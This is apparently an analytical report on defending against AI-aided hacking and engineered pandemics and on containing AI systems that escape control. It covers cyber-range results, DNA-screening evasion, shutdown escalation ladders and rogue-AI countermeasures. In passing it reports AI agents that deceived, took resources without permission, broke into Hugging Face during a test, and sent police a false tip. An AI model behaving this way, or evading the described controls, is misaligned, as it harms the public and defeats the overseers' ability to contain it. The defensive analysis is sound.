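Narayanan and Kapoor also point to programs that automatically search software for flaws. These have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them, yet they have been used mainly for defence. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were painful. Early in the internet's history, for example, fifteen-year-olds took down major shopping sites and search engines. The two also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time. These are largely the same slow-moving organisations that Hendrycks and colleagues worry about, so the two sides mostly agree on who is vulnerable. They disagree about whether to protect those organisations by restricting attackers' tools or by improving the organisations' defences.

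Governments have so far done little to prepare for the spread of dangerous capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to the number of people who have to cooperate. To make a country's hospitals more secure, a legislature has to find the money, several agencies have to coordinate, and thousands of administrators have to do the work. To restrict an AI company, a president may only need to sign an order. Restriction also feels fair because the burden falls on the companies that created the danger. But if a government relies on restriction alone, the damage will be greater when the capability spreads, as with the levee effect.

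### Whether defenders can be ready in time

The slow pace of institutions is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. They expect AI to change the economy gradually because organisations take years to adopt new tools. Critics of *AI as Normal Technology* answer that this delay is a feature of organisations, not of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Slow adoption therefore holds back defenders much more than attackers.

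For instance, imagine a hospital network that needs 24 months to replace its vulnerable equipment, and take 6.5 months as the gap between closed and open-weight models in hacking. The time during which attackers have the new capability and the hospitals aren't ready is

months exposed = preparation time − advance warning − gap

| Policy | Advance warning | Gap | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
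| Start when the capability appears | 0 | 6.5 | 17.5 |
| Delay open release by six months | 0 | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| Forecast the capability a year ahead | 12 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Do both | 12 | 12.5 | 0 |

Neither measure is enough alone, but together they give the network just enough time. If AI begins to improve itself as quickly as Thompson fears, the gap could shrink and several new dangers could arrive at once. Toner admits she is pessimistic about our chances in that case.

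One country can't easily arrange the six-month delay alone. If the United States had banned open-weight models this autumn, attackers would still have had Kimi, which is ahead of Ergo on Raschka's measure. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. According to Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the agencies no longer think powerful hacking tools can be limited to people with good intentions.

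For hacking, preparing is probably better than restricting. Hacking skills are hard to separate from ordinary programming, so a lasting restriction would take a useful tool away from millions of people, and most victims of a cyberattack can recover and prepare better for the next one. Biology is different because the first successful attack could kill millions. A ban on publishing models that match expert virologists would affect far fewer legitimate users, and even a delay of a few months could help a great deal if governments used it to prepare for a pandemic. China would have to agree to the ban, since it currently produces the best open-weight models. It might have reason to, because a pandemic that started elsewhere could reach China too.

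## How can the damage from AI-aided cyberattacks and pandemics be reduced?

Hackers and viruses do most of their damage by spreading from one computer or person to the next. Defenders can make attacks less likely to start, for example by repairing software or checking who is ordering DNA. They can also limit the damage once an attack has started by separating networks, keeping backups, cleaning the air and vaccinating people. Defenders need both approaches because AI has made it much easier to break into computer networks and may eventually make it much easier to build a virus.

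### What AI can already do to a network

AISI measures how well AI models can hack by having them attack simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, which had weak defences and a way in that AISI had planted. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which follows many standard security practices and has no planted way in.

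Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, as the institute reported on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The median times and costs come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
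| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the models refuse to help with hacking. The network had automated security controls, but nobody was watching it or responding. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no passwords.

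Because of the mistake, the result is weak evidence about breaking in from outside, but much better evidence about what happens after an employee opens a malicious attachment and lets an attacker in. AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". Besides applying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools.

Real products are harder. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges in tests on real software and hardware, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

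Criminals have been slower to take advantage of AI than these tests might suggest. In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). They were using AI to find old mistakes faster and in more places, often with cheap open-weight models. Organisations could therefore have stopped many of these attacks with precautions they already knew about.

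### Repairing software before attackers find the flaws

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but withheld it from the general public because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. On 9 June, Anthropic released to everyone Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations therefore had about two months before ordinary customers got a similar model, and longer before criminals could use one without safeguards.

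How much they gained from this is uncertain. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but couldn't tell whether it was much better in practice at finding them. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, so early access may have helped them less than the model's reputation suggests.

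In a smaller exercise with a clearer result, AISI staff spent two weeks using leading models to search a test copy of their research platform for configuration errors. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

After a flaw is found, the software's maker has to write a repair (a patch), and every user has to install it. Before everyone has done so, attackers can study the patch to work out what the flaw was, as Epoch AI showed with Firefox. The number of patches is also growing. Major companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*.

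After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer of their systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Few hospitals or waterworks can do that today. To explain why, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, cites security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. For example, a hospital's engineers need permission to restart a server, whereas a criminal doesn't mind if his AI agent crashes it.

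Patching makes break-ins rarer. It also reduces the total damage from a campaign against thousands of organisations, because fewer of them are vulnerable. But it does little to limit the damage to a hospital once an attacker is inside and has stolen an administrator's password.

### The cost of patching in a hurry

A rushed patch can itself cause an outage. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, separate failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. According to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), the government and the companies had no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. But the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's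 outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

That is one outage out of at least five, so the week's outages are weak evidence that patching is making computer systems less reliable overall. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. Still, bad updates are a well-established danger. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines had to cancel flights and hospitals had to cancel appointments.

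The usual precaution is to install a patch on a few computers first. Suppose an electricity company has 10,000 computers and installs 100 patches a year, and one patch in a hundred crashes every computer that receives it. If the company installs each patch everywhere at once, it would lose all 10,000 computers about once a year. If it tries each patch on 100 computers for a day first, it would lose only those 100, but attackers would have an extra day to exploit the flaw the patch fixes on the other computers.

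Whether to patch a computer immediately or test the patch first depends on how easily attackers can reach the computer. A public web server needs its patch within hours, even at some risk of a crash. Computers that control circuit breakers can wait for a proper test if attackers can't reach them from the internet. Separating networks therefore makes it safer to take time over testing, and it also limits how far an attacker can get.

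### Proving that software is safe

Programmers could avoid much of this patching by writing software with fewer flaws. In formal verification, they write a mathematical proof that a program can never do a particular thing, such as overwrite memory it shouldn't touch, and a computer checks every step. The proof covers every input it describes, including those that no one would think to try in an ordinary test.

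Until recently, formal verification was too slow for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, free code that other programs reuse. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude also found flaws that people had missed for years, and sometimes had to fix them before the proof would work.

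The guarantees are narrow. One is that test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error, provided they do one thing at a time, run on a RISC-V chip and receive inputs below a set size. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 chips, which are harder to describe mathematically. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering everything a complete program does on such a chip under Linux. The proof applies to the finished machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler that translated the programmer's text into that code.

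Nobody has measured how many attacks such proofs prevent. They should make some break-ins much rarer, because they rule out flaws that attackers could otherwise exploit. However, attackers can still break into software that works exactly as its programmers intended if its default password was never changed.

### After an attacker gets in

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recently tested the defences of two organisations, with their agreement, by attacking both at the same time. One provides government services and the other runs a water and wastewater system. At the first, the testers got into a web application that still had its default passwords and used it to send convincing emails from an internal address. At both, they eventually took over the whole Windows network and reached the systems that the organisation considered most sensitive, according to IntelFusions'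 *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026).

One of the two security teams noticed the first malicious program and disconnected the affected computers in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. The other had so many false alarms that it never responded to the real ones, and the testers read its email to check whether anybody had noticed them. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) confirms that only one team contained the initial intrusion. That team's quick reactions delayed the testers but didn't keep them out permanently.

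The fastest solution of Zero Energy took over five hours. A team that can disconnect a computer in twenty minutes would have many chances to interrupt an attack of that length, if it noticed the attack. AISI didn't test whether the models could hide from defenders, so the solution time is a reason to employ such a team but not to rely on it.

Separating the network limits the damage when an intrusion goes unnoticed. An office worker's laptop doesn't need to reach the computers that control the pumps, so the water company can put them on different networks with only a few well-guarded connections between them. A company can separate its most dangerous equipment first, within weeks, but it may need years to reorganise the rest. There is little good evidence on how much this slows down an AI attacker. AISI plans to test models on Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network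 and one with a foothold inside. Comparing the results should at least show how much of the attacker's work is getting in and how much is moving around afterwards.

If an attack succeeds, quick recovery can limit the damage. For attacks on infrastructure, Bernardi and colleagues list remedies that include spare equipment, plans for rapid repair and compensation for victims. Manual backups also help. In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at about thirty substations in Ukraine and cut off power to roughly 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. The hackers had also damaged the control systems, which took months to repair, so the blackout could have lasted far longer if the crews had not known how to work without them.

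Data backups matter just as much, and they must be kept where the attacker can't reach them. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya destroyed most of the shipping company Maersk's computer systems, including nearly every copy of a directory its network needed to function. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) reports that one copy survived because a power cut in Ghana had happened to disconnect it. Staff used it to help rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in about ten days. Maersk still lost between $250 million and $300 million, but it would have lost much more without that copy. An AI agent with fifteen hours inside a network has time to look for the backups too, so a company should deliberately keep at least one copy disconnected and practise restoring from it.

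### Whether AI helps beginners make a virus

An attacker with a stolen password needs only a computer, but somebody who wants to start a pandemic also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can supply that skill. Between June and August 2025, they randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Both groups worked in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

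Only 5.2 per cent of the group with AI and 6.6 per cent of the group without it finished the core set of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and it succeeded at growing cells 69 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the other group. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or may have more than doubled the success rate.

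This is reassuring about beginners who used the models of mid-2025, but much less informative about December 2026, when the leading models are several generations newer. Such results can age quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range, and its successors solved it before the end of the year. Models may not improve as fast at biology, because they can't practise growing cells as cheaply as they can practise hacking. The trial also didn't include trained biologists, who would need less help with hands-on lab work and might gain more from a model that can draw on the literature.

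### Checking who buys DNA

Most laboratories order DNA from specialised companies, which can screen each order by comparing its sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. The comparison is automatic and fast, but a person has to investigate suspicious cases.

AI can also help people get around the comparison. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025), Microsoft researchers and their colleagues used protein-design tools to rewrite toxins so that their sequences looked different but the proteins might still work. Some screening programs missed many of the new versions. The makers then improved the programs, which went on to miss only about 3 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The researchers did all this on computers, so nobody knows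 how many of the proteins would have been dangerous.

Screening makes attacks rarer, but it doesn't reduce the number of people who fall ill once somebody has released a virus, and a determined buyer can look for a company that doesn't screen. Measures that keep dangerous biological knowledge out of AI models also make attacks rarer without limiting the harm after a release. AISI found in October 2026 that removing such material from the training data of open-weight protein models works well, but that further training might undo it. These barriers are still worth having because preventing an attack is better than keeping it small.

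### Noticing an outbreak early

Early warning is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially at first. If the number of infections doubles every three days, then noticing the outbreak two weeks sooner means noticing it when it is much smaller:

2^(14 ÷ 3) ≈ 25 times fewer infections

Doctors usually notice a new disease when several patients turn up with strange symptoms. That may be too late for a virus that spreads for weeks before it makes people ill. Laboratories can instead test sewage for viruses, which covers everyone who uses the sewers, including people who feel well. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone in the city had been paralysed, and the health service offered an extra vaccine dose to all children in London aged one to nine.

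The scientists knew which virus to look for and already had a vaccine for it. To find an unfamiliar engineered virus, a laboratory would have to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for anything suspicious or growing quickly. This costs more and works less well when only a few people are infected. Detection also shrinks an outbreak only if somebody acts on the warning, so its value depends on what response measures are ready.

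### Slowing the spread

Epidemiologists describe how contagious a disease is by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people that each case infects when nobody is immune. A standard equation gives the share of the population, z, that eventually catches the disease if nothing interrupts it:

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

A person escapes the disease only if nobody passes it to them. If a share z of the population catches it and each of them passes it to R others at random, people are exposed Rz times on average. The chance of never being exposed is then e^(−Rz), so that share of the population escapes and the rest catch it.

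With R = 3, about 94 per cent of people are eventually infected, compared with about 58 per cent with R = 1.5. Below R = 1, each case produces less than one new case on average, so the outbreak dies out. The equation assumes that people mix evenly and don't change their behaviour as the disease spreads. Real epidemics are more complicated, but they also change suddenly at R = 1.

This makes it misleading to judge each measure by itself. Suppose that a virus with R = 3 reaches the region of five million people, and that masks reduce its spread by 30 per cent, cleaner indoor air by another 30 per cent, and finding and isolating cases by 40 per cent. These percentages are invented, and the reductions multiply:

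| Measures in use | R | Share eventually infected | People infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 94% | 4.7 million |
| Masks | 2.1 | 82% | 4.1 million |
| Masks and cleaner air | 1.47 | 56% | 2.8 million |
| Masks, cleaner air and isolation | 0.88 | The outbreak dies out | About 850, if 100 people were infected at the start |

Masks alone spare only about one person in eight from infection, but combined with the other two measures they help to stop the outbreak. All three have to stay in place until the outbreak is over or people are immune. If they are lifted sooner, R goes back up while nearly everybody can still catch the disease.

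The effect of masks depends on how good they are and how many people wear them. A tightly fitted N95 respirator filters out at least 95 per cent of the particles that are hardest to catch. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck et al., 2022) reports a trial in 600 villages in Bangladesh. Free masks and encouragement raised mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent, and about 9 per cent fewer people had symptomatic COVID-19 confirmed by antibodies. Most people still weren't wearing a mask, and the masks were cloth or surgical ones, so masks should prevent considerably more illness in a population that has good respirators and fears the disease.

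Respirators can protect people from the day an outbreak starts, but only if somebody has already bought them. Hospitals ran short in 2020 when every country tried to buy them at once. Reusable respirators last for months of use and can be stored for years. A government that can't afford them for everybody could start with the people who keep hospitals, power and water running, since a blackout during a pandemic would add to the deaths from the virus.

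Cleaner indoor air can protect people even when they forget to wear masks. Buildings can bring in more fresh air, filter indoor air, or kill germs with ultraviolet light. *Increasing ventilation reduces SARS-CoV-2 airborne transmission in schools* (Buonanno et al., 2022) reports that in Italy's Marche region, pupils in classrooms with mechanical ventilation had a risk of infection at least 74 per cent lower than pupils in other classrooms. But only 316 of more than 10,000 classrooms had such systems, and the schools with them may have differed in other ways.

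In a less encouraging randomised trial, Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) put ultraviolet lamps in the common areas of Australian care homes and found no statistically significant fall in the rate of respiratory infections, although a further analysis suggested a modest benefit. Residents could still infect one another in rooms without lamps. The effect across a whole city probably lies between these two results, and it depends on how many of the places where people meet have clean air.

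Refitting a country's buildings takes years, so it has to be finished before an attack. Unlike a stockpile, the refit is useful in the meantime, since cleaner air may also reduce ordinary flu and colds. Respirators and clean air also work against almost any airborne germ, so defenders don't have to guess which one an attacker will choose.

### Vaccines and the time they need

Vaccines take time to develop because they have to match the disease. In 2020, Britain approved the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was exceptionally fast. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from the disease in their first year of use. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international research fund, wants to reduce the development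 time to 100 days by preparing vaccine designs for whole families of viruses in advance.

Even 100 days may be too long if nothing slows the virus. Suppose again that infections double every three days when R = 3, starting with 100 people. The virus would infect millions of people in the region within seven weeks, and the vaccine would arrive when the outbreak was nearly over. With masks and cleaner air, R falls to 1.47. If each round of infection takes as long as before, infections then double only about every eight and a half days:

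infections after 100 days = 100 × 2^(100 ÷ 8.55) ≈ 330,000

That is about 7 per cent of the region, so most people could still benefit from a vaccine. After 326 days, the epidemic would be over and more than half the population would have caught the disease. The faster vaccine therefore helps far more in a region that has already slowed the virus. After approval, factories still have to make the doses and nurses have to give them, so the region's respirators need to last several more months.

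## What can be done once an AI system is out of control?

Hospital generators and respirators reduce the harm from an attack, but they do nothing to stop the AI system behind it. If the grid agent is still running after crews restore the power, it can cut the power off again. Gruetzemacher divides the work of stopping such a system into five steps, much like those that security teams already follow after a break-in:

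| Step | What responders do | In the grid case |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice that something is wrong | Operators see breakers opening that nobody ordered open |
| Verification | Confirm that an AI system is responsible | Engineers rule out a storm, a faulty sensor and a human hacker |
| Containment | Stop the system from operating and spreading | They cut the agent off from the breakers and from other networks |
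| Neutralisation | Make sure it can't start again | They replace the affected computers and software |
| Recovery | Restore services and correct what went wrong | Crews reconnect the region one district at a time |

These steps are for emergencies in which regaining control is extremely costly but still possible. If regaining control were impossible, a response plan would be useless. Gruetzemacher wants to prevent such cases with security measures based on physical limits that no system can get around.

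### Noticing the problem and confirming it

Gruetzemacher's framework starts at containment and does not cover the first two steps, which may be the hardest. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND found that governments and developers had no shared view of which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs to look for. Detection depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Developers also know little about what people do with open-weight models after downloading them.

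The speed of detection matters because containment may not work if a system has already gained control of significant resources. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that a model running on its own computers had sent the police a false tip, even though the model wasn't trying to avoid attention.

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, suggests applying a method from intelligence agencies to AI. Intelligence analysts list in advance the signs that would come before an attack, then watch for several appearing together. IST has since used the method on several incidents from 2026. In one, an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, IST expresses concern that similar behaviour, including deception and taking resources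 without permission, appeared in separate incidents.

Jen Easterly, who led the American cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes a council to put such signs together. It would regularly ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of the latest signals is, and what to do if it is true. She thinks the government could set this up without a new agency or law, according to the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*.

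The source of an attack may be unclear even when the attack itself is obvious. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the American president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They most needed to know who or what was behind the attack. If they blamed a foreign government by mistake, they might retaliate against a country that was also a victim, while the agents kept running.

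### Automatic cut-offs for accidents

How responders should contain a loss of control depends on whether an AI system is working against them. Gruetzemacher calls a loss of control adversarial if an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental if it results from the way systems are connected or from people's dependence on them. For example, if several companies' AI agents traded electricity and reacted to one another within milliseconds, they could use up the region's reserves before an operator understood what was happening, even though none of them was trying to cause a blackout.

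For accidents like this, he recommends automatic cut-offs. Disconnecting the trading agents from each other would stop the spiral, since each was only reacting to the others. American stock exchanges have a similar cut-off, which halts trading, usually for 15 minutes, when the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day. Power grids disconnect equipment when the frequency of the current moves too far from normal, and nuclear reactors shut down when a measurement leaves its safe range. None of these cut-offs needs anyone's approval, and people can reset them once they understand the problem, so a false alarm usually does little harm.

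A company could install such cut-offs in its own systems, for example by limiting how many decisions an agent can make per second. Governments could prepare to divide national networks into sections, and several countries could agree on procedures for shutting systems down at the same time. Gruetzemacher thinks much of this could start now without much political difficulty, because the public already accepts similar devices elsewhere.

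He also wants cut-offs to fail safe, so that a broken cut-off disconnects the AI system instead of leaving it running. Many nuclear reactors work this way. Electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so if the power fails, the rods drop in and stop the chain reaction.

But disconnecting a system doesn't always make it safe. In March 2011, the three running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down automatically when an earthquake struck. Their fuel still needed cooling, and all three melted down after a tsunami knocked out power to the pumps. Likewise, if the grid agent is cut off, a simpler control program or a trained crew needs to take over its work.

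Automatic cut-offs would also work poorly in one of Gruetzemacher's own examples of accidental loss of control, in which people depend on AI for so long that they lose the skills to manage without it. The loss is gradual, so there is no sudden event to trigger a cut-off. By the time anyone wants to use one, it would do more damage than it would have years earlier.

### Escalation against a system that resists

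A fixed rule is less reliable against a system that can adapt to it, so for adversarial cases Gruetzemacher wants officials to choose each measure deliberately. They would start with the least damaging, get approval from a higher authority for each more drastic step, and keep every measure in place until they had confirmed that the threat was gone. He borrows the idea of an escalation ladder from Cold War nuclear strategy, but uses it mainly to keep the response proportionate rather than to send the opponent a message.

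He sorts the measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt:

| Class | What it disrupts | For an accident | Against a system that resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | Automatic kill switches, human approval at checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it |
| 1 | Data centres, networks and robots on a large scale | Emergency orders to shut down AI systems and divide national networks | Shutting down networks and denying the system computing power |
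| 2 | Power supply and industrial production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic harm |

As a rough rule, officials should move up a class when the incident is doing about as much damage as the next class of measures would. Shutting down one data centre to stop a flood of malicious software is easy to justify. Class 2 measures would probably affect billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water, so Gruetzemacher reserves them for when humanity is about to lose control of its future. He considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for that class because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe, except possibly in an emergency when people could no longer give or carry out the order.

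Some of the response classes in the table may not be usable in practice. Gruetzemacher expects a big jump between the first two, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to be in only two or three. Officials might have to go from isolating a building to disrupting a country's networks within hours. Class 2 also requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real, and he admits that it may be impossible to reach that confidence quickly.

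Officials would also need to determine early on whether they faced an accident or an adversary, and Gruetzemacher doesn't explain how. If they mistook a hostile system for an accident, they might reset the cut-off and reconnect it. The opposite mistake might keep a network down for days over a fault that ended as soon as they broke the connection.

### Stopping a system that has spread around the world

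*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three responses to the extreme case of an AI system that has spread across the world, or soon will, and threatens people on a massive scale. The United States could conceivably carry out any of the three alone and at short notice.

**An electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon detonated high above the Earth produces a pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. The pulse is strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so to cover a tenth of it would take

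0.1 × 150,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations

The damage is also unpredictable. A windowless, metal-clad building weakens the electromagnetic pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. The power grid could be damaged more than the computers, and people would need electricity to fight the system afterwards. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for the start of a war and launch their own weapons.

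Engineers could try to shut down the internet by interfering with the systems that direct traffic and look up addresses, or by physically disconnecting important equipment. This might slow a rogue system's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. But the internet has many alternative routes and no central switch, so some of it would probably keep working. Hospitals and shops would also lose services they depend on.

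**Specialised AI tools** could either find and destroy the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. If they worked, they would do less collateral damage than the other two options, but they are still hypothetical and could get out of control themselves.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. His evidence supports a fairly narrow claim, because he deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. Gruetzemacher is more hopeful about networks and argues that a partial shutdown could still help. He would save the AI tools for after containment, when there is more time. They disagree mostly about how useful it is to slow a system down. Slowing it could be very useful if responders know how they will use the extra time.

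### Making sure it doesn't start again

Containment only restrains a system. If officials lift the restrictions while the system can still run, they return to where they were before the shutdown, but with a tired population and fewer supplies. After an accident, neutralising the threat may only require removing the connection that let the trading agents react to one another. The operators could then restart everything in a restricted safe mode and look for remaining faults.

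A system that resists may try to outlast the restrictions, and responders could find it hard to prove that it is gone. The surest ways to deal with it are to keep some restrictions indefinitely or to replace the affected networks and computers. Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would do either, given the expense and the pressure to restore services, unless the disaster had been close to existential.

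Recovery could take a long time after a Class 1 or Class 2 response. Supply chains depend on computers for ordering, payment and transport, so even an outage of several days could leave shops empty. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery partly by whether people can still change course afterwards. If a government restored electricity within a week but kept its emergency powers for ten years, its citizens would have lost some of their control over the future.

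### Surviving the shutdown

Authorities sometimes cut off power on purpose. In February 2021, operators of the Texas grid disconnected millions of homes during a winter storm because the whole grid was minutes from a collapse that could have lasted weeks. Texas later attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from the cold. The operators had clear authority to give the order, and they could see the danger in the grid's falling frequency. Officials dealing with a rogue AI system might have neither clear authority to order a shutdown nor such a direct measure of the danger.

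Their decision would depend on how likely the threat is to be real and how much harm the shutdown would do. Leaving aside other costs, a shutdown saves lives on average if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the threat is real, L is the number of lives the shutdown would save if so, and C is the number of people it would kill either way. Suppose, with invented figures, that shutting down power in the region of five million people would save 8,000 lives if the threat is real:

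| State of the region | Deaths caused by the shutdown | Probability needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | 2,000 | 25% |
| Prepared | 200 | 2.5% |

In the unprepared region, leaders should wait until the chance of a real emergency is at least one in four. Preparation lets them act on much weaker evidence, and so usually earlier. Gruetzemacher expects leaders to hesitate less if they know that people will survive, and therefore considers preparing for the shutdown a way to reduce existential risk.

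If leaders always acted at the lower threshold of 2.5 per cent, they would order about 39 unnecessary shutdowns for every necessary one, and the public would soon stop cooperating. Preparation therefore doesn't remove the need to verify the threat. When a few hours of checking could settle the question, waiting is usually better unless the harm is growing quickly.

Gruetzemacher's priorities are food, medicine and power. He considers food the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though he says no state has acted on their findings. Medicine is harder to plan for because hospitals need many different drugs and some don't keep for long. Losing natural gas would be especially dangerous in cold countries in winter. The region could store food close to where people live, stock more medicine in pharmacies, and have shops practise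 selling groceries without electronic payments. These supplies would also help after an earthquake or an ordinary cyberattack.

He adds that preparation might deter a hostile system by making the threat of shutdown more credible and a takeover harder to plan. This assumes that the system weighs its chances much as a cautious general would, so deterrence is a weaker reason to prepare than saving lives.

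### Keeping the emergency small

Responders can stay in Class 0 more often if no single system has much access to begin with. Stix and colleagues recommend three checks that don't require anyone to understand a model's goals. First, the company should consider where it is deploying the system. Power grids, armed forces and AI research need extra caution, and someone should work out how a failure there could spread to other systems. Second, the company should ask whether the system needs each of its tools and connections, and consider everything the system could do with them. Third, the company should give the system only the permissions its task requires.

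If the grid agent can reach the breakers in only one district, engineers can disconnect that district's controls by hand without touching the national network.

Stix and colleagues doubt that such limits will hold everywhere, since companies and governments will be under pressure to give capable systems more access. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough capability and access that one failure could set off a loss of control. The failure could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger. They therefore recommend emergency plans that are broad and easy to put into effect, alongside continued testing and monitoring. They argue on theoretical grounds that such a failure is very likely eventually, but they don't estimate when. Emergency plans are worth making even if the probability is fairly low,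 because making them takes little effort compared with the harm they address.

### Which governments are ready

Many governments have started to prepare for AI incidents, though there is little public evidence of detailed plans for loss of control in particular. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information up to the end of August, including the United States, China, Britain, India and Brazil. The share with relatively stable arrangements was

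- about two-thirds for monitoring risks
- about 40 per cent for emergency response and recovery
- about a quarter for reporting incidents and near misses
- under 30 per cent for notifying other countries and holding joint exercises.

These figures cover AI incidents of every kind. A country could do well on emergency response because it handles AI-aided fraud efficiently, and still not know how to stop a system that resists. The figures wouldn't include secret plans, so the real numbers may be somewhat better.

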